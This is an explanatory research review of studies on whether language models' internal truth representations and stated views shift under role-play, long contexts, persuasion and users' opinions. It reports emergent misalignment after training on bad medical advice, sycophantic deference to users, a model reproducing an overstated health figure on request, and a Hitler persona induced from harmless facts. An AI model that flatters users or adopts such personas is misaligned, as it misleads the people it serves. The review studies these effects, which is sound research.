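The problem also appears without a probe. Schouten and colleagues scored Llama 2 7B's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect". Scrambled and unrelated premises scored 0.96 and 0.90 on EntailmentBank, close to the results for the probe trained without premises. The repeated word "correct" may explain part of this, but if so, the repetition affects the model's own predictions as well as the probe's.

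Other evidence also suggests that the results depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B, but all four kinds did better than chance on every subject in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Some of what Schouten and colleagues found may therefore reflect the weakness of Llama 2. However, a larger model did not always do better. With logistic regression probes trained without premises, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had lower error scores for irrelevant text than the smaller Llama 2 on the statements about photographs, but higher ones on EntailmentBank.

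In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the probe as the cause by training and testing a new one on each kind of altered text. The alterations were typos, changes in word order and translation. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary writing. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are brittle. This is reasonable for changes in word order, but heavy typos can also make a statement harder to understand without removing the knowledge needed to judge it.

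Even retrained probes can miss information, because researchers usually read activations at only one position in the text. In two other models, Pradhan and Goley could detect whether statistics were valid when a claim appeared alone, with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the claim appeared among four sources, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. But they read the activations at the end of the prompt and tested whether each probe transferred to a different subject. Information about the impossible interval might still have been present at the interval itself, or in a form specific to the claim's subject.

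Both seem to be at fault, in proportions that depend on the model and the probe's training data. Neither fully explains the reversals in Gemma 3 27B, where the factuality margin on generic questions held up while the answers to the chakras questions all ended up wrong. A tendency to accept assertions fits that pattern better, though it would have to depend on framing, since stories full of false claims had little effect.

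These studies cannot show whether Gemma's shifts follow what the context supports, because the probe studies did not examine source reliability, and most studies of source reliability did not use a probe.

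## Whether a model in a role keeps the facts

If a conversation changes only what a model infers about who is speaking, telling the model to play a character should have much the same effect. Its answers should change to suit the character, but its estimate of the facts should not. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black, is the closest test of this so far. It found that Llama 3.3 70B can answer fluently as Charles Darwin while a truth probe still scores Darwin's mistakes well below his correct beliefs. This seems to conflict with the result for Gemma 3 27B, where right answers about chakras no longer ranked above wrong ones after the chakras conversation.

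### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

Ten of the characters are historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. Historical characters suit the purpose because we know roughly what they believed, and a modern model can identify their errors.

The main comparison is between false claims the character would have accepted and false claims he would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. The two sets of claims match in topic, so a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike. If playing Darwin raises the score of the aether claim more than that of the Sun claim, the role has affected what the probe measures.

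Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama its roles in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, which described the character's identity, era and way of speaking. The second put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the context, without naming the character. The third, persona fine-tuning, changed the model's weights by training it on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, character training, went further by training the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character over its own usual replies, and then training it on descriptions of itself in the character's voice.

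Most of these methods reliably produced the character. Another model judged that replies to questions such as "Who are you?" fitted the character 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% after persona fine-tuning. With biographical examples, the rate was only 50.4%, even with all 32 in the context. It ranged from 0% for some obscure people to 80–100% for some famous ones, so the results for in-context examples partly come from a model that was not in the role.

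### What the roles did to the truth scores

The researchers trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text. To test it, they put each claim in the user's turn and read the activations at the claim's last token. Scores generally fell when the model took on a role, even for simple facts that people in every era have accepted. The researchers therefore compared how far the scores fell:

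protection gap = change in accepted falsehoods − change in rejected falsehoods.

If the falsehoods Darwin accepted fell by 0.5 in log odds and those he rejected fell by 1.4, the gap would be 0.9. At layer 56 of Llama, the average gap was 0.86 for system prompts, 0.46 for in-context examples, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning and 0.56 for character training. With each method, the gap was positive for at least 14 of the 15 characters. A rise of 0.86 in log odds would take a probability of 20% to about 37%.

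A role does selectively protect the falsehoods its character accepts, but they still score well below truths. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones, the accepted falsehoods reached 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for truths that the characters also accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. These are plausible claims that educated people once believed, and the probe already scored them well above ordinary falsehoods before any role-play.

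A probe trained on plain text may not work on text in chat format, and on Llama it worked only in the deeper layers. At layer 56 it ranked held-out true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The study's results from layer 30, including the comparison between a matching biography and those of other people, therefore deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

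The study's probe for what a character would endorse had a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003, where 0 is a right angle), so the truth probe was probably not just detecting endorsement. But the endorsement probe may detect only whether a claim is a discredited theory, which does not depend on who is speaking. The result may therefore reveal little about how a model keeps track of the speaker in a conversation.

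### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

The behavioural tests presented a false claim as the model's own, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table gives Llama's results after each kind of training. The last row is a contrast case explained below.

| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
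| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model rarely stood by the character's mistakes. In an example from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether fills all space. When told that many experts disagree, it replies, still as Darwin, that it is not a physicist and should not have sounded so certain.

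Darwin is a slightly awkward example because the model's instructions describe him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so a retreat under pressure may show only that the model plays him well. Better evidence is that the fine-tuned models defended the characters' correct beliefs 64.9% of the time. A character should be about as sure of the aether as of other things that everyone around him took for granted. If the model gives up the aether far more often than it gives up the correct beliefs, its own knowledge of which beliefs are true is probably affecting the performance.

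Character training made the model's commitment much firmer. The model defended 62.3% of accepted falsehoods but only 13.5% of rejected ones, so the training did not just make it back down less in general. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

Character training changed something about the model's representation of truth, but it is harder to say how far the truth scores moved, because the measured size depends heavily on the probe and scale. The study reports a rise of 0.12, but elsewhere it gives the same number as the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, so the figure may not be comparable with the others in the table. At layer 56, the gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model and 0.04 with the original probe. It was 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction and reset only the 0 and 1 points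 of the scale. All three figures are positive, and 61% of the gap measured with the retrained probe remained after the researchers removed the endorsement direction from the activations.

### Training that does change what scores as true

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned replies to 6% of open-ended, non-medical questions, up from zero. False claims that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28 on the truth scale, while plain factual errors rose by only 0.01.

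This is a useful check on the role-play results, because if no training had moved the truth scores, the small changes under persona fine-tuning might only have meant that the probe was insensitive. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Both models were trained on 7,049 examples, but the one trained to answer as Ada Lovelace defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its false claims 45.8% of the time.

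The 56% in the table covers all 13 categories of claim tested, including ordinary factual errors, whereas the rise of 0.28 covers only the two historical categories. The misaligned model often defended false statements whose truth scores had hardly moved. Across categories, how often it defended a claim was not significantly related to how far the claim's score had risen. It defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it wasn't refusing to back down on everything. But much of its defense of false claims seems to be a separate effect of the training, so the 56% is not the share of falsehoods that the model had come to represent as true.

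Another way to move the truth scores is to train a model on documents that describe a different world. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, made four sets of synthetic news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about why people use AI chatbots. In the first set, most users want to help others. In the second they want to exploit others, in the third they want to advance their own legitimate interests, and in the fourth they just want to finish a task. Each set had 12,358 training documents, matched in task and setting. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

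They then took a truth direction from the original model, fitted on statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the trained copies. In each copy, the direction scored the claims of that copy's own world as truer than those of the rival worlds, and the effect held when the researchers negated the claims. The training also affected decisions. In a game where the model could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it, the copy trained on stories of exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Behaviour matched stated trust less closely when partners had no record. This copy sent such strangers more than the original model did, although it reported lower trust in people.

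These results fit the distinction between learning about a speaker and learning about the world. Three hundred answers in Darwin's voice are evidence about Darwin, whereas thousands of documents that treat a claim as an established finding are evidence about the world, even if they are artificial. Training on the documents changed how the truth direction classified that claim. But it used far more text, and the model had little knowledge to overturn because there is no well-established fact about why most people use chatbots. All of this training also changed the model's weights, which a conversation can't do.

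### Where a model keeps someone else's belief

To play a believer without losing the facts, a model has to represent the believer's view and the facts in a separable form. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) gave early evidence that a small model can do this. In one of the paper's stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, which a colleague then replaces with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B the story followed by a claim about what the jug contains, then trained probes on the model's attention heads to predict whether the claim was true and whether Noor would believe it.

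Many heads encoded the truth. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both. Zhu and colleagues also steered the model along a direction for false claims that the character believes. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about false beliefs and fell from 95% to 85% on questions about true beliefs. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect, so the model appears to use this information.

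In later experiments on Anna's cup, Steele and colleagues also deleted the part of the activations that selects between her belief and reality. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the component for belief cut accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and deleting the component for reality cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

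They also found that the ability to infer a character's beliefs from what the character could see appears somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. This may help explain why Lampinen and colleagues saw little change in the smallest Gemma, since a model that can't track what someone else believes can't shift towards that person's beliefs. But the model families differ, and the smallest Gemma's trouble with long contexts could also explain the result.

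The stories about Noor and the sentences about Anna both state the facts, so neither experiment shows that a model can keep a character's beliefs separate from facts the model must recall from its stored knowledge.

### Assertion without belief

A sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle, and the usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used sentences of this kind to test whether 12 language models connect what people say with what they believe.

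The models seemed to handle sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe it" well. Overall, they accepted them more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences. They also adjusted to context. If a pupil called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, her words make sense, because reading aloud isn't asserting. This change of setting raised the models' acceptance by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 without, while ordinary sentences gained only 6 and 15 points. So models can distinguish a sincere claim from recited words, which speaker inference requires.

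Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the judgements come from reasoning about the speaker. They used a framework in which a listener applies Bayes' rule to what speakers with different evidence and beliefs would say, and they asked the models to judge separately as the speaker and as the listener. Suppose Robin's evidence shows that it is raining, but she believes it isn't. When asked what Robin could say, the models answered only that it isn't raining. A listener who reasoned from this should conclude that Robin could not have said the paradoxical sentence. But when asked who could have said it, the models included someone in Robin's position. Letting the models reason at length made such mismatches more common.

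The models' written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases, and the models tended to apply a remembered rule about the paradox. Many textbooks discuss this paradox, so it prompts more recall than a conversation about chakras would. Still, such recall weakens one of the more obvious tests of speaker inference, because a model that correctly reports what a believer would say may be repeating what it has read about believers rather than inferring anything about this speaker.

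### Why Gemma reversed and Llama did not

The two probe studies differ in almost every part of their designs, so they conflict less directly than they first appear to. A third study, by von Klinski and colleagues, helps because it tested the same Gemma model and the same Llama model with short instructions to play people with false beliefs.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues |
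| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Source of the role | A conversation in which the Assistant makes the claims | Instructions, biography or training | A one-sentence instruction |
| Subjects | Chakras, machine consciousness | Outdated science and history | Astrology, conspiracies, fiction, outdated science |
| Probe's training data | Yes/no questions, with and without opposite day | Plain true and false statements | Statements, negations, and questions with an order to answer wrongly |
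| Where the probe reads | The word "Yes" or "No" | The last word of a user's statement | The marker that ends the Assistant's reply |
| Result | Wrong answers score as more factual | The character's mistakes stay below truths | Right answers usually rank above wrong ones |

The model alone does not explain the difference, because Gemma reversed on chakras, yet a probe separated its right answers from wrong ones well in most of the roles that von Klinski and colleagues tested. They placed right and wrong answers after the same character instruction, and the probe ranked right answers higher with an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and 0.900 on Gemma. Gemma's scores varied more across characters, falling to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

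A spiritual subject doesn't seem to be enough to cause a reversal either. On Gemma, the same probe scored 0.999 when the model played a dogmatic astrologer and 0.843 when it played a life coach who teaches that thoughts shape reality. The questions still differ, though, because Von Klinski and colleagues kept only those that the default Assistant answered correctly, whereas Gemma's beliefs about chakras may have been fragile from the start. None of the characters held disputed beliefs about the model's own consciousness, so the other reversal has no close comparison.

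The probe's training data can produce a reversal. On Gemma, an earlier version of the probe was trained without examples of an order to answer wrongly. When a character privately held a false belief, it scored 0.000, ranking every wrong answer above every right one. Adding those examples raised the score to 0.999. Lampinen and colleagues had added opposite-day examples for much the same purpose, but their probe reversed with or without them. Their result therefore can't be explained simply by a lack of such examples, though other differences in the training data, such as the use of full sentences and negations, could still explain it.

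The position where a probe reads the activations is a more plausible explanation. When von Klinski and colleagues moved a simple probe on Llama from the last word of an answer to the marker after it, its AUROC with characters rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results change little when the Assistant makes the statement instead of the user, so the speaker is probably not the main issue in their case. However, Tran cites earlier work showing that information about truth is concentrated in the exact answer tokens, which would favour reading at "Yes" or "No".

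The mechanism that Steele and colleagues describe suggests how position might matter. If a model selects whose version to report when it reaches a question, activations at the answer would contain the result of that selection, which after the role-play could be the believer's answer. The model might not make the same selection at a statement in the user's turn, because a statement doesn't need an answer. This is a guess, and none of the three studies compared the two positions in a long conversation.

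The remaining difference is the conversation. A one-sentence instruction assigns the model a character but includes no argument for any belief. The biographies that Sturgeon and colleagues used were longer, but they described the person's life, and they produced the intended character only about half the time. In the chakras transcript, the Assistant itself makes the disputed claims over several turns.

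What the participants say is more likely to explain the shifts than the conversation's length alone. Gemma's scores on generic questions held up in the same conversation, and its scores in the debate about consciousness changed each time it changed sides. Tran also cites a study of two models working together, in which one model's assertion shifted the other's representation of whether a claim was true.

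Role-play therefore explains the Gemma results less completely than it seemed to. If taking on a role were enough to reverse a good truth probe, the short instructions should have reversed it, since all the models voiced the characters' false beliefs when told to play them. Gemma may still have separated fact from falsehood after the chakras conversation, while the probe used there picked up the speaker's answer. Or making the claims turn after turn may have had an effect that an instruction does not, which could include changing the model's estimate of the world.

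A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could apply both probes to Gemma after the full chakras transcript and after a one-sentence instruction to play a believer, reading each probe at the answer word and at the end of the reply. They would need to use only questions that Gemma reliably answers correctly in a fresh chat. If the probe from von Klinski and colleagues still ranked the right answers higher after the transcript, the original reversal would mostly reflect how and where the first probe was read. If both probes reversed after the transcript and neither did after the instruction, it would be much harder to argue that the conversation had only given the model a role to play.

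## Changes in stated views and actions over long contexts

Most of the probe studies do not establish whether a long context changes what a model later says and does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six models, with contexts ranging from a few rounds of argument to 80,000 words of political writing.

They asked a model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, then asked the question again. If x is the question, y the answer and c the added context, a belief shift is a change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c). They defined a shift in behaviour the same way, with an action in place of the answer. Some of the actions were tool calls, which are requests a model sends to software. The definition covers changes from any cause, so a "belief shift" can occur without any change in world credence.

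### Debate, persuasion and reading

In some contexts, a second model tried to change the first one's position. It either argued the opposite side in a debate or spent up to ten rounds using a single persuasion technique, such as giving relevant facts or appealing to values. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would fulfil and the other would refuse.

In other contexts, the model read political texts or researched them on the web, without anyone trying to persuade it, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Half of the texts leaned conservative and half progressive. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

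| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
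| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

Persuasion affected GPT-5 even more than debate did. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the other model argued by giving facts. In debate, its agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved an average of 29 points away from the side it had started on.

During persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed most of their answers in the early rounds, while changes in their actions kept growing up to the tenth round. To test the effect of reading, Geng and colleagues picked two conservative and two progressive texts that had visible effects and showed models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of them. The effect of the conservative texts generally grew with length. The progressive texts either had an effect early or had almost none, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

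Inference about who is speaking can be much faster than this. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama 3.2 3B, used a probe to track the model's estimate of the user's age. When someone of a different age took over the conversation unannounced, the estimate adjusted within about two turns. A simple switch of speaker should therefore produce a faster change than the slow growth seen over a long book, though an author's politics may take longer to infer than a child's age.

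A longer text could produce a larger shift by supplying more good arguments, more evidence about the author, or more opportunity for corruption, so the growth doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The test based on how a shift develops doesn't work here because it needs a speaker who turns out to be unreliable, and nothing in these books discredits their authors.

### Whether actions follow statements

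Actions matter because playing a role explains what a model says more easily than what it chooses to do outside that role. In one tool task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing. It denied entry, and a second model, acting as judge, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer with any political views might do the same, so a change in this decision would be weak evidence of a change in views on immigration.

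The figures also fit poorly with the idea that actions follow statements. Grok 4 changed far fewer answers after research than after reading, yet its actions changed about equally often after both. The choice of persuasion technique significantly affected the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but not their actions. Geng and colleagues describe the match as partial. Even where the percentages are similar, the answers and actions that changed could concern different questions, so it would be better to check whether both moved to the same side on the same question.

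These tasks only partly test whether the model uses its changed views outside the role. The checkpoint is a new situation, but the earlier discussion or book is still in the context, and nothing there indicates that the exercise is over or that a different user has arrived.

### Persuaded, accommodating or corrupted?

Some of the smaller shifts may be ordinary variation between answers. Before reading the texts, GPT-5 took the conservative side on 21.6% of the survey questions. That share rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones, an average shift of 4.3 points toward the text's side. But 13.5% of answers changed. If all of them had moved toward the text's side, the average shift would have been 13.5 points, so many must have moved against the text.

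Good arguments might explain the much larger shifts after debate, though variation can't. The researchers had models write the dilemmas and told them to avoid any with an obviously correct answer. In one, street artists have a permit to assemble but not to use loudspeakers, and the city must decide whether to let them perform. Someone who changed sides after several rounds of discussion wouldn't be making an obvious mistake.

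The same is true of some of the requests. One asks for a guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it, and the guide could serve as advice on bribery. Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals often persuaded the other model that a request might be harmful. In such a case, the change could be an improvement.

The models may also have been accommodating a user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 people, averaging about 34,000 tokens per person. They had two models explain political topics with and without a participant's chats in the context, and the participants rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. Including the chats raised these ratings only when the model could infer the participant's politics, and the increase was roughly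 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that some changes over long contexts depend on what the model infers about the user.

Such guesses don't explain every change, though. In a separate test of personal advice, Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that didn't come from the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change after real conversations.

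A few controls would help separate these causes in the Geng experiments. Asking the questions again after 80,000 words on an unrelated subject would measure ordinary variation. Replacing strong arguments with weak ones of the same length would show whether the quality of the evidence matters. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of how to train sycophancy out of models, describes a useful design for this. It pairs each question with two contexts that support opposite answers, then adds an authority's assertion at one of three strengths, or none. A good reasoner's answer should depend on the context, not the added pressure. If a model's answers shifted as far after weak arguments as after strong ones, and its choices for a new user shifted with them, corruption would become the more likely explanation.

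### Updates measured against Bayes' rule

Several studies run versions of the source test by comparing models' responses to other people's opinions with what Bayes' rule would allow. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, do this without needing to know the right answer. They ask a model for the prior probability of an outcome X, and for the probability of some evidence E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule then determines the probability the model should give X after seeing E.

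Suppose a model assigns X a prior probability of 0.5 and puts the probability of the evidence at 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if it isn't. The evidence should double the odds, raising the probability of X to 0.67. If the model outputs 0.8 instead, its estimates are inconsistent. This check also works for moral questions, where nobody can say what the right credence is, but it measures consistency, not truth.

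Atwell and colleagues used it on moral judgements, cultural norms and predictions of how a conversation would end. They presented the evidence alone, then with the opinion of a named third party, then with the same opinion from the user. The table shows how far, in log odds, each step moved the models' stated probabilities towards the opinion.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Making it the user's opinion instead |
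| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A log-odds change of 1.16 raises a probability from 50% to 76%, while a change of 0.08 raises it only to 52%. The two small Llama models followed the user and ignored the third party. Neither person had any stated expertise, so this looks like deference to the user rather than a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini shifted mainly because someone held the opinion, regardless of who. Shapira and colleagues found a mix of both patterns in newer models, which followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But when the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the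 source.

Deference was not the main reason that these models departed from Bayes' rule. With no opinion in the prompt, their typical error was already between 0.20 and 0.45 on the probability scale, and adding the user's opinion changed it little overall. Atwell and colleagues also report that deference increased the error when a model had already overshot the target, but moving further past a target always increases the error. Their target does not count the user's opinion as evidence, so a small move towards a well-informed user's opinion would count as an error even if it were reasonable.

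Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind…*, stated how accurate the source was, which makes the standard more exact. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice supposedly from another model. The researchers measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy.

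If an adviser is right with probability r, its advice should multiply the odds of the option it recommends by r/(1 − r). Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of Gemma's answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7. Gemma would then be 63% confident and should keep its answer. On average, however, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, an overreaction of that size would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.095 times as far as it should have.

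When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and its initial confidence was below about 77%, opposing advice changed its choice more than half the time, even when the source was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Under the source test, this pattern is expected if corruption is the cause, although Gemma may have learned in training to change its answer whenever someone disagrees.

Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 when there was no advice. The model's own answer isn't new evidence, so giving it this weight is the opposite of the discounting that Ortega and colleagues recommend. This could make a long role-play more damaging, because the Assistant's earlier claims would support its later ones. But when the researchers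 replaced Gemma's answer to an easy question about even numbers with the wrong one, it abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time.

The experiment also provides the baseline that the reading study lacks. The experiment's averages imply that Gemma changed its answer about 12% of the time without any new information, when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden. That is close to GPT-5's 13.5% after reading. The models and questions differ, so the comparison makes noise of that size plausible but doesn't establish that GPT-5's shifts were noise.

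More recent models differ widely in how much their expressed confidence follows the user's. For *Pander Score* (2026), Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt wrote prompts that express different degrees of belief in 349 claims, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. They removed prompts that contained new evidence and had other models judge how much confidence each prompt and reply expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log odds on the prompt's. At a score of 28, raising the user's expressed belief from 20% to 80% raises a reply's expressed confidence from 50% to about 68%.

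In results from August 2026, scores for ordinary questions ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero, to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model's score rose, with Fable 5 reaching 19 and GLM-5.2 reaching 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. In one task, the user wanted a sign that overstated a health risk. Grok 4.6 repeated the inflated number, while Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected number.

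This complicates the use of actions as evidence. A model may carry out a task on a premise it would dispute if asked, so its actions can change while its estimate of the world stays the same. The two sets of prompts differed in more than the form of the request, and the size of the scores depends on which model judges the replies, but all 18 models tested showed the increase. Each prompt was a single message, so the scores don't show whether the effect grows over a conversation.

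### A whole persona from harmless facts

A context can also change answers on subjects it never mentions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. Each fact was harmless on its own, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border or a taste in music. After about six such facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after 15, nearly always.

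The researchers then asked about other subjects, including the model's views on gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the behaviour developers want. The average rating fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with Hitler's views, it fell only from about 91 to 74.

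The scope test predicts this pattern for speaker inference. The facts contained no argument for any political or moral view, so they gave the model no reason to change its own, but they identified a person whose views it had learned in training. The share of answers in which the model claimed to be Hitler also followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues proposed.

A second experiment is closer to the attribution test. Berczi and colleagues mixed the biographical answers with ordinary answers from an AI assistant and put markers around the biographical ones. When the final question also had the markers, the model nearly always answered as Hitler. Without them, its answers stayed closer to the assistant's. Moving the markers to the assistant's answers reversed the result. The model could therefore keep two speakers apart within one context and switch between them on a small cue.

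The effect requires a recognisable character. Up to 90 in-context examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change of persona, although training on the same material does produce one. Facts about American presidents changed the persona, but less strongly than facts about Hitler did.

Role-play probably explains most of this. A reader who tried a similar prompt found that Llama often remarked on the pattern and discussed "the individual in question" instead of taking on his persona. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that persona induction from context is largely role-play. The truth-probe results in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* are consistent with this. Even after facts of this kind, the probes scored the characters' mistaken claims below true ones.

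A political book could have a similar effect by revealing its author's whole outlook. Geng and colleagues tested whether shifts in a model's answers after reading depended on the sentences most relevant to each survey question. On a selection of three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and still changed 83–90% when up to 200 of the most relevant sentences were blanked out. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information about the topic.

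Speaker inference would explain this well, because a reader can often guess a conservative author's view of gun control from chapters on other topics. But the relevant sentences alone changed 77–90% of Grok's answers, so specific information also had a large effect. And a long book contains thousands of sentences, so removing 200 may leave many relevant arguments.
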